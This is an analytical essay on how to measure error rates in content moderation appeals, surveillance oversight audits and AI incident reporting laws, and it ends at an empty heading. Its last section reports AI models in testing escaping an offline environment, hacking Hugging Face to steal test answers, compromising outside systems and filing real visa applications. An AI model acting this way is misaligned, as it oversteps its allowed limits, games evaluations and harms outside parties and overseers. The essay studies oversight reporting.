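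A reversal rate can also be based on very few rulings. Automattic's *Report Appeals* lists 161 appeals from people who disagreed with its response to their reports. The company approved none, rejected two and classed 159 as invalid, so its reversal rate of zero is based on only two cases.

### Forty-five million complaints

*DSA Appeals, By the Numbers* adds up the complaint figures that very large platforms reported for July to December 2025. The platforms that disclosed outcomes decided 45.3 million complaints and fully or partly reversed 17.7 million decisions, or 39.1%. Reversal rates varied widely between services.

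| Service | Complaints | Reversed |
|---|---|---|
| Google Search | 17.8 million | not disclosed |
| TikTok | 15.4 million | 46.2% |
| Instagram | 8.7 million | 39.9% |
| YouTube | 7.0 million | 9.6% |
| Facebook | 6.6 million | 30.1% |
| Google Shopping | 2.3 million | 90.3% |
| SHEIN | 0.5 million | 93.5% |
| Amazon | 0.4 million | 67.1% |
| Snapchat | 0.1 million | 11.8% |

The 39.1% rate excludes Google Search, which received more complaints than any other service. If Google decided all 17.8 million of those complaints, the overall rate could be anywhere from 28% to 56%. The European Commission's *Two years of Digital Services Act allows 50 million content moderation decisions* (2026) reports a lower rate, with platforms reversing 30% of the 165 million decisions users had appealed since the DSA took effect. This may be because earlier rates were lower, or because the Commission included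 complaints without a disclosed outcome in its total.

Google's own report for the previous half-year allows a partial check on the YouTube figure. It gives a reversal rate of 56% for user content and 36% for ads, or 40% combined. The later figure of 9.6% also appears to combine the two. Between the two periods, reversals fell from about 867,000 to about 673,000, while complaints more than tripled. If complaints had stayed level, the rate would have fallen only to about 31%. The rest of the fall came from the extra complaints, which may have been hopeless appeals or the result of a new way of counting.

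YouTube also reported 1,516,915 suspensions for "manifestly unfounded complaints" in the second half of 2025. This total may count blocked appeals, and one person could account for many of them. In the previous half-year, Google stated that YouTube did not restrict users' ability to complain, and separately listed 114,362 blocked appeals about YouTube ads. *DSA Appeals, By the Numbers* nevertheless treats the later total as suspensions of people.

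Platforms and regulators have not settled these questions. They met on December 2, 2026 to discuss data quality and inconsistencies in DSA reporting, among other things, according to the European Commission's *Workshop on transparency obligations for content moderation under the Digital Services Act* (2026).

### Many errors or a fair appeal

A system can have a high reversal rate but very few known errors. In the first half of 2025, EU users appealed fewer than 0.07% of Google Shopping's automated actions. Google reversed its decision in 71% of the appeals it closed, but these reversals made up less than 0.05% of all the automated actions. The system may have been accurate, with sellers appealing only its rare, obvious mistakes, or it may have made many mistakes that most sellers got around by uploading the product again.

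Reversal rates also vary with the kind of penalty. Most of YouTube's reversals for user content in that period concerned limits on payments to creators. Google says this is expected, because these creators can appeal easily and Google encourages them to do so. By contrast, Google reversed its decision in only 7% of complaints in a category that includes terminations of whole Google accounts. Apple reversed its decision in eight of 370 account appeals, or 2% (Rijo, 2026, *Apple pulled App Store ads that had served 12.3 million impressions*). A low rate could mean that companies take more care before they close an account, or that they are more reluctant to reopen one.

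Comparing reversals with all decisions, rather than with complaints, can change how platforms rank. TikTok reversed a larger share of complaints than Instagram. But TikTok's reversals equalled about 4% of the decisions that Trujillo and colleagues found for it in the EU database, while Instagram's equalled about 6.5%. These figures are rough because some complaints concern content that a platform left up, and others concern decisions from an earlier period.

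A platform should publish the reason for each reversal so that readers can tell corrected errors from leniency. If a reviewer reverses a decision on the same evidence and under the same rule, the first decision was probably wrong. But if the reversal came after a seller supplied a missing safety certificate, the first decision may have been right at the time. The platform could also have someone re-judge a sample of successful appeals without knowing the outcomes.

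### When the platform sends no evidence

EU users can also take a dispute to an independent body, whose rulings do not bind the platform. In the second half of 2025, these bodies decided 7,770 disputes and ruled against the platform in 85.5% of them. *DSA Appeals, By the Numbers* suggests that stronger cases may reach this stage, or that platforms judge their own decisions too leniently. The rate is probably also high because platforms often fail to send the evidence.

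Appeals Centre Europe, a dispute body in Dublin, made 10,285 decisions from April 2025 to March 2026, according to its *Transparency Report*. The centre asks the platform for the disputed content. If the platform doesn't provide it within 30 days, the centre may issue a default decision in the user's favour because the platform supplied no evidence.

| Result | Decisions | Share of all decisions | Share of reviewed cases |
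|---|---|---|---|
| Default decision for the user | 7,378 | 72% | – |
| Overturned after review | 1,714 | 17% | 59% |
| Upheld after review | 1,193 | 12% | 41% |

The centre ruled against the platform in 88% of all cases, but in only 59% of the cases where it saw the content. If it had seen the content in every case, it could have overturned anywhere from 17% to 88% of the platform's decisions.

The missing cases differ from the reviewed ones. Roughly 5,000 of the defaults concerned suspended accounts, but the centre reviewed fewer than 150 suspensions and overturned 35% of them. It overturned 52% of the removals it reviewed and 63% of the decisions to leave content up. If it had overturned the defaults in each group at the same rate as the reviewed cases, the overall rate would be about 47%, lower than either published figure. That is a guess, because a platform may be slower to send evidence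 when its case is weak.

A default is therefore better evidence of poor cooperation than of a wrong decision. The centre complains that platforms sometimes say they cannot find the content, or send only the text of a user's profile. YouTube blamed the centre for lacking the necessary privacy safeguards, according to *YouTube, platforms not cooperating enough on EU content disputes*. YouTube and the centre have since agreed on how to share data. Even so, Google sent only two of the more than 850 items the centre requested between October 2025 and September 2026, according to Appeals Centre Europe's *Transparency Report Reveals Extent of Scams on Social Media* (2026).

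The same update gives an overturn rate after review of 74%, up from 59%. A larger share of scam cases probably explains some of the increase but not all of it. The centre had reviewed only 45 disputes about scams left online by March 2026. By September it had handled more than 1,000 and found rule violations in 86%, according to EconoTimes' *EU Appeals Center Finds Rule Breaches in 86% of 1,000+ Scam Cases* (2026). Adding 1,000 such cases to the 2,907 reviewed in the earlier period would raise the rate from 59% to about 66%.

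User Rights, a Berlin dispute body, has a similar gap between its two rates. Eder and Russo, who work for User Rights, report with colleagues in *State of Play of DSA Dispute Settlement* that the body found the platform's decision unjustified in 84.4% of concluded cases but in 72.1% of those with a substantive legal review. In 35.8% of completed cases, the platform corrected its decision before any ruling. A dispute body should therefore list early corrections, defaults and rulings on the merits separately.

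A successful appeal may also change nothing. TikTok's final handling of the content matched User Rights' recommendation in almost 90% of cases, compared with about 13% for Meta's platforms. Google reported 66 full or partial rulings against it on the merits in the first half of 2025 and implemented none of them.

### How much the counts can prove

Appeal figures do set limits on how many decisions were wrong. Let D be the number of decisions, A the number of appeals and R the number of reversals, and suppose the platform has ruled correctly on every appeal. Then R of the appealed decisions were wrong and the other A − R were right. Nobody has checked the remaining D − A decisions, so anywhere from none to all of them could be wrong. The number of wrong decisions therefore lies between R and R + D − A. Dividing by D gives the bounds:

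R/D ≤ share of wrong decisions ≤ (R + D − A)/D

The gap between the two bounds is (D − A)/D, the share of decisions that nobody appealed. If users appeal 3% of a platform's decisions, the gap is 97 percentage points, however the appeals turn out. Only other evidence, such as a random audit, can narrow it.

The lower bound is more reliable than the upper bound. Agarwal, Sohi and Cornelison (2026), three Meta employees, point out in their theoretical paper *Accounting for Trust and Safety* that it holds no matter who chooses to appeal. If most people affected by mistakes don't appeal, the lower bound is still valid but further below the true figure. The upper bound also depends on rejected appeals having been rightly rejected, which is doubtful when the second reviewer follows the same flawed rules as the first.

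Reviewers sometimes reverse a decision because they saw new evidence or out of goodwill, rather than to correct an error. If ε is the share of such reversals, the lower bound on the error rate becomes (1 − ε)R/D. Agarwal and colleagues give the example of a platform that promises an error rate of at most 3%, then reverses 47,000 of a million removals, or 4.7%. To defend its claim, the platform would have to show that more than 36.2% of those reversals did not correct an error.

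This test requires a target that the platform set in advance, and the DSA does not require platforms to set one. The reversals must also come from the same set of decisions they are divided by. Suppose a platform removes a million posts in the spring and 100,000 in the summer, and reverses 20,000 of the spring removals in the summer. A reader who divided the summer's reversals by the summer's removals would infer an error rate of at least 20%, even if every summer removal was right. Platforms should therefore group reversals by the date of the original decision.

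### Anthropic's account bans

Anthropic publishes all three numbers for the accounts it bans. Its *System Trust and Reporting* (2026) covers the first half of 2026, and an earlier edition gave the figures for the second half of 2025. The older rows come from Anthropic's *System Trust and Reporting* (2025) and *Platform Security* (2025).

| Period | Bans | Appeals | Overturned | Reversal rate | Possible share of wrong bans |
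|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| July–December 2024 | 1.1 million | 36,000 | 1,500 | 4.2% | 0.1% to 97% |
| January–June 2025 | 690,000 | 35,000 | 1,000 | 2.9% | 0.1% to 95% |
| July–December 2025 | 1.45 million | 52,000 | 1,700 | 3.3% | 0.1% to 97% |
| January–June 2026 | 11.4 million | 398,000 | 42,000 | 10.6% | 0.4% to 97% |

For the latest period, the lower bound on the share of bans that were wrong is 42,000 divided by 11.4 million, or 0.4%. The upper bound is 42,000 plus the roughly 11 million bans without an appeal, divided by 11.4 million, or 97%. The appeal figures don't rule out the upper bound, though it is implausible. The calculation also assumes that Anthropic has ruled on all 398,000 appeals and that these appeals concern bans from the same six months.

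Bans and appeals rose nearly eightfold from one half-year to the next, while reversals rose about 25-fold. Anthropic does not explain why the reversal rate tripled. The company relies on classifiers, AI models that detect particular violations, and a new or stricter one may have flagged more innocent users. At the old rate, 398,000 appeals would have produced about 13,000 reversals, and the other 29,000 could also have come from a single faulty rule that banned people wrongly.

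The bans may also have been as accurate as before. Anthropic could have hired more reviewers, told them to give users the benefit of the doubt, or started counting accounts it restored for other reasons. An easier appeal form might have helped more wrongly banned people appeal. Appeals per 100 bans hardly changed, from 3.6 to 3.5, but different people may have been appealing.

Two other explanations, wider grounds for bans and a backlog of appeals, look weaker. In the first half of 2025, Anthropic's page listed only Usage Policy violations as grounds for a ban. The next edition added violations of its terms of service and its rules on supported countries, but the reversal rate for that period was still 3.3%. The wider grounds could explain the later jump only if Anthropic began to enforce them more heavily in 2026. A backlog is also unlikely to be the main cause, because at most about 50,000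 appeals could have been left over from the previous half-year, and more than half of them would have had to succeed. Anthropic could settle much of this by publishing the numbers of bans, appeals and reversals by ground and by the month of the ban.

### Measures that nobody can appeal

People rarely appeal against a measure they don't know about. If an agency secretly monitors 1,000 people and none of them finds out, nobody will appeal and no decision will be reversed, so the share of wrong decisions could be anywhere from 0% to 100%. The agency could still truthfully state in its annual report that no court had overturned any of the measures. The same is true when a platform shows a user's posts to fewer people without telling them.

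In one-sided proceedings, the official who requested the measure is usually the only party who can appeal, and has no reason to appeal a grant. Suppose a court grants 900 of 1,000 requests and refuses 100, and that 90 of the grants and ten of the refusals are wrong. Officials appeal 20 of the refusals, and the court's decision is reversed in the ten that were wrong. The published reversal rate would be 50%, and a reader might conclude that the court was too strict, although it made nine wrongful grants for every wrongful refusal.

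The US surveillance court's 2002 case followed this pattern. The government appealed after the judges narrowed two applications, and it won. A judge who dislikes being overruled also has a reason to grant doubtful requests, because only a refusal can be appealed. A regime could reduce this imbalance by letting an independent advocate appeal against grants. It should then publish appeals against grants and appeals against refusals separately, along with the total number of grants and refusals.

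Notification figures would show how many people had a chance to object. For each year's measures, a regime should publish how many people the measures affected, how many of them it has told after one, two and five years, and how many it has decided never to tell. It should also count the notices that gave reasons and explained how to appeal, because someone told only of "a measure under the Act" has little basis for an appeal. For measures that people know about, Agarwal and colleagues recommend reporting the share of decisions that were open to appeal.

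Suppose an agency monitors 1,000 people and later notifies 200 of them. Of those 200, 40 complain and ten win, so the reversal rate is 25%. The ten who win are 1% of everyone monitored and 5% of those notified. Readers could apply the 5% to the other 800 people only if the agency had not chosen whom to notify. An agency that notifies people only when its files are in good order would have few complaints and few reversals. A safer rule would require the agency to notify people on a fixed date unless a judge postpones it, and to publish the number of postponements.

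## Finding errors that nobody appeals

In a random audit, independent reviewers re-decide randomly chosen cases, whether or not anyone appealed. This can reveal many of the errors that appeals miss. Based on Anthropic's appeal figures for the first half of 2026, the share of bans that were wrong could be anywhere from 0.4% to 97%, because about 11 million bans were never appealed. If auditors re-decided a random 1,000 of those 11 million and found 50 wrong, then after adding the known reversals they would estimate that about 5% of all bans were wrong, with a 95% confidence interval of 3.9% to 6.5%.

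### How a random audit works

Auditors should define in writing what counts as an error before they see any cases. If a panel suspends an account on evidence that looks sound but later proves false, it ruled correctly on the evidence it had, but the owner wrongly lost the account. An audit should count such cases separately from bad rulings, because better reviewers would fix only the bad rulings.

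After the year has ended, someone outside the regime then draws cases from a complete, numbered list of decisions, so that officials can't tidy the chosen files in advance. Grants and refusals need separate draws. Suppose a regime made 9,900 grants and 100 refusals. A draw of 400 from the whole list would include only about four refusals, so the auditors take 300 grants and all 100 refusals. They find that 15 of the grants (5%) and 20 of the refusals (20%) were wrong. That suggests about 495 wrongful grants and 20 wrongful refusals, or 5.2% of all decisions. Dividing the 35 errors by the 400 audited cases would give 8.8%, which is too high because refusals are over-represented in the sample.

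The auditors receive the request and the evidence as the reviewer saw them, but not the ruling, because people who know the first ruling tend to agree with it. The published result should give the number of disagreements in each direction, the margin of error, and the number of cases the auditors could not re-decide because the file was missing.

For a margin of error m at the usual 95% confidence level, the required sample is roughly

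n = 1.96² × p(1 − p) ÷ m²

where p is the error rate the auditors expect. If they have no idea, they can use 50%, which gives the largest sample.

| Margin of error | Sample if p is 50% | Sample if p is 10% |
|---|---|---|
| 5 points either way | 385 | 139 |
| 2 points either way | 2,401 | 865 |
| 1 point either way | 9,604 | 3,458 |

Halving the margin of error quadruples the number of cases to review. The total number of decisions hardly affects the sample size unless that total is small, so 385 cases would be enough for a million bans or ten million. For the 257 applications that the US surveillance court received in 2025, a correction for small totals reduces the sample from 385 to 155.

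An audit that finds no errors doesn't show that every decision was correct. If the true error rate is p, the chance of drawing n cases without an error is (1 − p)ⁿ. That chance falls to 5% when p is about 3/n, so a clean audit of n cases is still compatible with a true rate of up to about 3/n. If an audit of 300 cases finds no errors, up to 1% of all decisions could still be wrong, or 100 a year in a regime that makes 10,000 decisions a year.

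### Twenty-nine surveillance applications

Re-deciding a case from its file works only if the file is accurate. The US Justice Department's inspector general, an internal watchdog, tested the accuracy of the FBI's files. Since 2001 the FBI has required agents to support every factual claim in a surveillance application with a document in an accuracy folder, known as a Woods file. The FBI introduced the rule after the surveillance court raised concerns about errors in 75 applications.

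In December 2019 the inspector general reported serious errors or omissions in all four applications the FBI had made to monitor Carter Page, a former adviser to Donald Trump's 2016 campaign. To find out whether other applications had similar problems, auditors visited eight FBI field offices and compared 29 approved applications with their Woods files. They published initial results in March 2020, and the DOJ Office of the Inspector General's *Audit of the Federal Bureau of Investigation’s Execution of Its Woods Procedures* (2021) gives the full account.

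The FBI could not find the original Woods file for four of the 29 applications, and for three of those it did not know whether a file had ever existed. In each of the other 25, the auditors found claims that conflicted with the file or lacked support in it, about 20 per application and about 65 in the worst. Lawyers from the FBI and the Justice Department then searched other records and confirmed 209 errors in 27 of the 29 applications. They found adequate support for another 209 claims, but it had not been in the Woods files. The FBI also checked its Woods files for more than 7,000 applications and found that at least 183 were missing or incomplete.

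The Department of Justice stressed how few of the errors mattered. In July 2020, its *Supplemental Response to the Court's Order Dated April 3, 2020* (2020) listed 201 non-material errors and two material ones, and argued that neither material error invalidated the court's approval. The *Statement of Assistant Attorney General for National Security John C. Demers* repeated the point publicly in August. By October, the Department had reported 209 errors, four of them material.

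The 29 applications contained more than 6,700 factual claims, according to an FBI sworn statement quoted by the Jacksonville Free Press. The same errors therefore produce very different rates:

| | Any error | Material error |
|---|---|---|
| Errors per factual claim | 209 per 6,700 (3%) | 4 per 6,700 (0.06%) |
| Share of applications affected | 27 of 29 (93%) | 3 of 29 (10%) |

The rate per claim helps a supervisor judge how careful agents are, but the rate per application matters more to the person under surveillance, because the court approves or refuses the application as a whole.

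These percentages can't be extended to all 3,399 applications concerning Americans that the FBI made in those five years, because the auditors chose the 29 by judgement, to cover different offices and types of case. The Department found no error that undermined any of the 29 approvals, but even in a random sample, that result would be compatible with a true rate of about 10%, or some 340 applications. Several of the 29 also concerned the same person and repeated the same mistakes, so they provided less independent information than 29 unrelated applications would have. The auditors looked only at approved applications, so they could learn nothing about wrongful refusals.

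### Clerical, material and decisive errors

A clerical error is a slip, such as a misspelled name, that leaves the meaning intact. The Department called an error material if it could have influenced the court's finding of probable cause, the legal grounds for surveillance. An error is decisive if the reviewer would have ruled differently without it.

One application stated that the target had become sympathetic to a particular terrorist group, but the witness had spoken of radical Muslim causes in general. The Department classed the error as material because the court had to find that the target was an agent of that group. It did not consider the error decisive, because it thought the other evidence was sufficient. In the Page case, by contrast, the Department conceded that at least two of the four applications had lacked probable cause.

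| Type of error in the 29 applications | Number |
|---|---|
| Differs from the source document | 93 |
| Wrong date | 42 |
| Typing error | 38 |
| No supporting document found | 17 |
| Wrong source named | 15 |
| Material | 4 |

Not all non-material errors are clerical. In a press statement, the FBI said the non-material errors included misspelled words and slight date inaccuracies, but 124 of the 201 known at the time were neither typing nor date errors. According to one application, a target had returned from the country that worried the FBI, but the country in the file was on another continent. The Department counted this error as non-material, which may have been right given the rest of the evidence.

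The lawyers who decided which errors were material also had an interest in the outcome, because they worked in the office that had filed the applications. The inspector general gave no opinion on materiality. Field agents were even more lenient than the lawyers. In 30 instances, agents told the auditors that something was not an error, and the Department's lawyers later ruled that it was. One field office dismissed as "subjective" a problem that turned out to be a material omission. Before the audit, 34 internal review reports had listed about 390 problems and classed none of them as material. An outside panel should therefore grade the errors, or at least regrade a sample.

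emptywheel points out that comparing an application with its Woods file is also a poor way to find facts that an agent left out, and that such omissions were the most serious problem in the Page applications. In May 2020 the Department's lawyers began checking some applications for missing information as well. They planned to stop telling the FBI in advance which applications they would review.

The surveillance court had approved the 29 applications and the four against Page. A warrant with a misspelled word and one without legal grounds counted equally as successes in its approval rate.

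### Britain's yearly error count

Britain's Investigatory Powers Commissioner's Office (IPCO) oversees how police, spies and other public bodies use surveillance powers. The Bingham Centre's *Serious mistakes in exercising investigatory powers* lists three numbers that IPCO's annual report must give by law: how many errors the commissioner learned of, how many the commissioner judged serious, and how many people were informed about them. IPCO's *Investigatory Powers Commissioner’s Annual Report 2019* defines a serious error as one that caused someone "significant prejudice or harm". The commissioner must tell that person about the error if doing so is in the public interest.

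Four errors met this definition in 2025, according to EconoTimes' *UK Minister Defends Investigatory Powers as Act's 10th Anniversary Nears* (2026). Public bodies received 346,998 authorisations that year for communications data, which shows who contacted whom, when and where, but not what they said. There were no serious errors in 2024, but the rise to four is weak evidence that the risk grew. If the risk had been the same in both years, there would still have been a one-in-16 chance that all four errors fell in 2025.

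In the 2024 report, IPCO recorded 1,730 errors that led to the disclosure of communications data, equal to 0.5% of authorisations. It investigated nine as potentially serious. In these cases, police trying to reach people in danger went to the wrong address because of an administrative mistake. The commissioner decided that the people at those addresses had not suffered significant harm.

The British test grades an error by its harm to a person, and the American test grades it by its influence on a decision, so an error can rank low on one and high on the other. Most British communications-data errors are simple clerical slips, such as two swapped digits in a phone number, but even a slip like that can send the police to the wrong person's home. An oversight regime should grade each error on both scales.

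The definition of a serious error also covers only errors by public authorities, so the 360 communications-data errors that telecoms companies made in 2024 could not qualify, however much harm they caused. Early that year, a fault in one company's systems affected records sent to every police force in the country. IPCO satisfied itself that nobody had come to harm, but had little further role.

A bigger weakness is that public bodies report most of the errors themselves, so the total depends on how hard they look. MI5, the domestic intelligence agency, reported 113 errors involving bulk personal datasets in 2024, up from 43, after it tightened its checks on the reasons staff recorded for examining these large collections of data. Most of the errors were typing mistakes. When MI5 found it had failed to cut off access to one covert camera after the authorisation ended, it reviewed its other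 cameras and found ten more cases of late shutdown or late cancellation.

Some bodies also fail to report at all. Police in Northern Ireland ran two covert operations against journalists, in 2018 and 2023, but did not tell IPCO about them until 2025, after they had become public, according to Computer Weekly's *Northern Ireland police kept inspectors in dark over surveillance of journalists*. A random audit would also have missed them if the police had left them off the list inspectors sampled from. Inspectors therefore need access to payment records, equipment logs and other traces of an operation that an agency keeps for its own purposes.

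Other failures are hard to count. *British spy agency cannot account for thousands of data storage devices* (Martin, 2026) reports from IPCO's review of 2025 that the intelligence agency GCHQ cannot account for memory sticks, hard drives and other storage devices, which it numbers "in the thousands". Some may hold data collected under surveillance powers. Until GCHQ knows what was on them, nobody can say whether this is one error or many thousands, so an annual report needs room for a written description beside the table.

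### The accuracy that platforms report

The DSA requires very large platforms to assess their own automated moderation and publish the results for each official EU language. Trujillo and colleagues collected the overall accuracy scores for the second half of 2025, and most are close to perfect. Accuracy here is the share of all items that the software classified correctly.

The scores allow a check, because accuracy, precision and recall together imply how much of the tested content broke the rules. Let v be that share, r the recall and p the precision. The software misses v(1 − r) of all items and wrongly flags vr(1 − p)/p. Those are its only two kinds of mistake, so

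1 − accuracy = v × (1 − 2r + r/p)

For user content, YouTube reported an accuracy of 0.9892, a precision of 0.8635 and a recall of 0.0015. The formula gives a v of about 1.1%. In a million items, the numbers would be roughly these:

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Breaks the rules | 16 | 10,798 | 10,814 |
| Follows the rules | 3 | 989,183 | 989,186 |

Software that flagged nothing at all would have scored 98.919%, against 98.920% for YouTube's.

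YouTube's reported recall of 0.15% probably doesn't mean that its software misses 99.85% of forbidden content. Either recall is defined unusually here or the value is a mistake. YouTube also reported about 30 million actions on user content in those six months. If software had taken all of them with the precision and recall above, users in the EU would have had to post about 1.6 trillion items, or more than 3,000 for each of YouTube's 480 million monthly users there. Even if software took only a tenth of the actions, the figure would be over 300 items each, and most people who use YouTube only watch. YouTube might have divided the violations that software handled from start to finish by the violations found in any way. A reader has to know the definition, and whether all three scores come from the same sample, before drawing any conclusion about YouTube.

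The other platforms' scores raise similar doubts. The last column shows the formula's result for each of them, and some results are approximate because of rounding.

| Platform | Accuracy | Precision | Recall | Implied share that broke the rules |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Facebook | 1.00 | 0.96 | 0.52 | under 1% |
| Instagram | 1.00 | 0.97 | 0.73 | under 2% |
| LinkedIn | 0.99 | 0.98 | 0.87 | 7% |
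| YouTube (ads) | 0.977 | 0.963 | 0.9996 | 59% |
| Pinterest | 0.92 | 0.96 | 0.93 | 74% |
| X | 0.988 | 0.998 | 0.987 | 75% |
| TikTok | 0.918 | 0.976 | 0.938 | 96% |
| Snapchat | 0.84 | 0.94 | 0.95 | over 100% |

TikTok's scores imply that 96% of the items it tested broke its rules, which is implausible for its videos as a whole. TikTok may have tested its software mainly on content that was already under suspicion, in which case its recall of 0.938 leaves out violations that nobody suspected. Snapchat's three scores cannot all describe the same set of items, because together they imply a violation rate above 100%. Snapchat may have measured them on different samples. Facebook's accuracy score is 1.00 even though its recall score shows that it missed nearly half of the forbidden content.

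A platform should publish the four counts behind its scores, as in the table for YouTube, and explain how it chose the items and who labelled them. The sample has to include content that the software did not flag, or the recall score means little. The platform should also break its scores down by language, because software that works in English may fail in Maltese. Snapchat, TikTok and YouTube broke theirs down by country instead, and Pinterest gave no breakdown.

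### Disagreement, cost and shared assumptions

An auditor who disagrees with a decision has not necessarily found an error, because some decisions have no agreed right answer. The British judges who split five to four over the Iranian bank had the same evidence, and a tenth judge's view would not have made either side's ruling an error. Auditors can therefore compare how often they disagree with the reviewer and with each other. Suppose two auditors judge every case separately, and differ from each other in 8% of cases and from the original reviewer in 9%. The reviewer then agrees with them about as often as they agree with each other. If they instead differ from the reviewer in 25% of cases, the reviewer is either making mistakes or applying another standard.

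Simple agreement can mislead when nearly every case ends the same way. Two auditors who each approved 95% of cases at random would agree on 90.5% of them by luck. Cohen's kappa, a common statistic, corrects for this:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement)

If the two auditors agreed on 93% of cases, kappa would be about 0.26, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. Auditors with a score this low should not claim to have found the error rate. They could still report a case as a clear error if every auditor, working alone, rejected the original decision, and list the rest as contested.

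Auditing a sample takes less work than the total number of decisions suggests. If two auditors each spent 20 minutes per case on 1,000 account bans, the work would take 667 hours, or about four months for one person. Surveillance files take far longer, but there are fewer of them. A regime can also divide its decisions into groups, or strata, and focus on those where mistakes do most harm. A company that issued a million warnings and 10,000 permanent bans might audit 200 warnings and 800 bans, then weight the results by the size of each group.

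Random audits, however, are a poor way to find rare, serious errors. If all four of Britain's serious errors in 2025 had concerned communications data, a random sample of 1,000 authorisations would have had about a 1% chance of including any of them. A duty to report errors and targeted checks on the riskiest cases are better ways to find them. Britain's commissioner considers tracing an internet address to a home or a person the biggest risk, and the agencies have colleagues make extra checks in those cases. The regime should publish the results of targeted checks in a separate column, because auditors who check the riskiest cases will find a higher rate of error than there is elsewhere.

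The hardest problem is that auditors may share the reviewer's assumptions. People with the same training, manual and employer can make the same mistake and agree completely. The DOJ Office of the Inspector General warned that FBI agents and their supervisors know a case so well that they may believe a claim without confirming it. The supervisors had to check every claim against the Woods file, but the auditors generally found only a signature as evidence of those checks. The auditors recommended that the FBI consider having someone independent verify the file before applying to the court.

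A regime could also give part of each sample to a rotating outside panel, with members such as defence lawyers, retired judges and technical specialists who serve for a few years. Where files are secret, members would need security clearance, which narrows the choice and may favour people who already think like the agency. The inside and outside auditors should judge some of the same cases, and the regime should publish both sets of results. If the inside auditors found six errors in 200 cases and the outside panel found 24, the two groups should explain their disagreements in writing. Better files might settle the disputes about what the evidence shows, but the regime may need a clearer rule for those about how much harm is acceptable.

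## AI incident reporting

Whether an incident reporting rule is proportionate depends on how much work it requires, how many incidents go unreported, and what the authority does with the reports it gets. There is no approval rate to consider, because nobody asks for permission under such a rule. *Trust but Verify* (2026), a Carnegie Endowment report on California's AI safety law, describes the law as meant to produce evidence about AI risks for future policy. By that standard, even a rule that requires little work is hard to justify if it produces almost no reports or if nobody acts on them.

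### The laws and what they will make public

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, covers developers of frontier models, the models trained with the most computing power. Its incident section, which Counsel Stack reproduces, requires developers to report a "critical safety incident" to the state's Office of Emergency Services (Cal OES) within 15 days of discovering it. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the developer has 24 hours to tell a suitable authority, such as the police. The state's reporting form must ask for the date, the reasons the incident qualifies, a short description, and whether it involved the developer's internal use of the model. Members of the public can report incidents through the same confidential portal as developers, according to Cal OES's *Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (TFAIA)*.

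Incident reports are exempt from California's public records law. Instead, from January 1, 2027, the office must send the legislature and the governor an annual report with anonymised, aggregated information about the incidents it has reviewed. The requirement doesn't specify any figures, so a single total might satisfy it. The office must review developers' reports but can choose whether to review the public's, and the total need not include reports it hasn't reviewed.

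New York's RAISE Act takes effect on the same day, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). Developers will report incidents to a new office in the state's Department of Financial Services. Fisher Phillips' *New York governor signs sweeping AI safety law*, which predates the final amendments, gives developers 72 hours to report after determining that an incident occurred. It also describes annual public reports on AI safety risks. The amended Act gives the department broad rulemaking power, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). The department may therefore be able to require more detailed data than California does.

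Article 73 of the EU's AI Act requires providers of high-risk AI systems, such as those used in hiring, to report a serious incident within 15 days of becoming aware of it, or sooner if someone has died or critical infrastructure has been badly disrupted. The article applies from August 2, 2026, the Act's general start date. Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* explains that amendments in July postponed the main rules for many high-risk systems to December 2, 2027. The postponed sections include the rules that define a high-risk system, so Article 73 seems to be in force but to cover almost nothing until then.

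Most of these reports will go to national authorities, and some will go to the European Commission's AI Office. Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) describes the office as gaining sole supervision of certain systems. Article 73 doesn't require anyone to publish or count the reports. The Act's separate rules for general-purpose models, such as those behind chatbots, have applied since August 2025 and include a reporting duty for the most powerful models.

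The proposed federal FRONTIER Act has been before a House committee since July 23, 2026, according to LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026). Developers would have to report incidents to a new Under Secretary of Commerce, within 72 hours according to *Congress moves at tech pace*. The bill would also create licences for outside assessors and emergency powers over models. The public would see a register of large developers, their safety frameworks and redacted audits, but Office of Rep. Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* mentions no public count of incidents. The bill would bar states from imposing new incident-reporting duties and targets SB 53 and the RAISE Act, so it could end the state reports without replacing them.

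### The 2026 testing incidents

In July 2026 Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, disclosed that an AI agent had broken into its systems. Five days later, OpenAI revealed that its models were responsible. According to *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory* (Arnold and Llerena, 2026), OpenAI had been testing the models' hacking skills in an environment without internet access. The models found a previously unknown software flaw, reached the internet, and broke into Hugging Face to steal the answers to the test.

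An official from the Office of Emergency Services told California legislators in August that the hack "did not meet the threshold" for a report, according to Mission Local. California, New York and Illinois define a critical safety incident the same way. Arnold and Llerena note that three of the definition's four categories require actual harm, meaning bodily injury or worse. The fourth covers a model that deceives its developer to get around controls, but only outside a test designed to provoke this, and only if the deception shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe. Often nobody can tell whether those conditions are met without the investigation that the report is supposed to give the authority a reason to start.

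The office answered that SB 53 was never meant to make every cybersecurity incident at an AI company reportable. This proportionality argument would be good if each report triggered an audit or a shutdown, but it is weaker when the report is a short form.

Anthropic later disclosed that it had reviewed more than 141,000 test runs and found that its models had compromised systems at three organisations, according to Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (2026). Mission Local describes other cases, none of them covered by SB 53, at Meta and at a German website that OpenAI agents reportedly hijacked in May. *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance* (Hoefer, 2026) describes another Anthropic model that was supposed to fill in a practice copy of a government form. When the copy failed to load, the model found the real form on a State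 Department website and filed 20 incomplete visa applications between May and August.

By November, the Governor of California's *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026) was referring to "dozens of recent incidents" in which models had escaped from tests. Yet the first annual report under SB 53 could truthfully list no incidents, and a reader could not tell whether that meant nothing serious had happened, the definition was too narrow, or developers had ignored the law. Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the state assembly's privacy committee, said in August that it was unclear whether anyone was complying.

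California may widen the definition. In September, California's *Executive Order N-9-26* (2026) asked for advice on adding loss-of-control incidents, and the November recommendations include broader reporting. Voluntary federal guidance from October already goes further. Hoefer explains that it covers any significant uninstructed action by an agent that compromises its operator's controls, even if no one outside the company is affected.

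A wider definition would still not settle what counts as one incident. Mission Local reports that 700 agents took part in the Hugging Face hack, so it could count as one incident or 700. The visa applications could count as one incident or 20. A report should count each connected series of events once, then give the number of runs and outside organisations involved.

### Eighty-one days in Philadelphia

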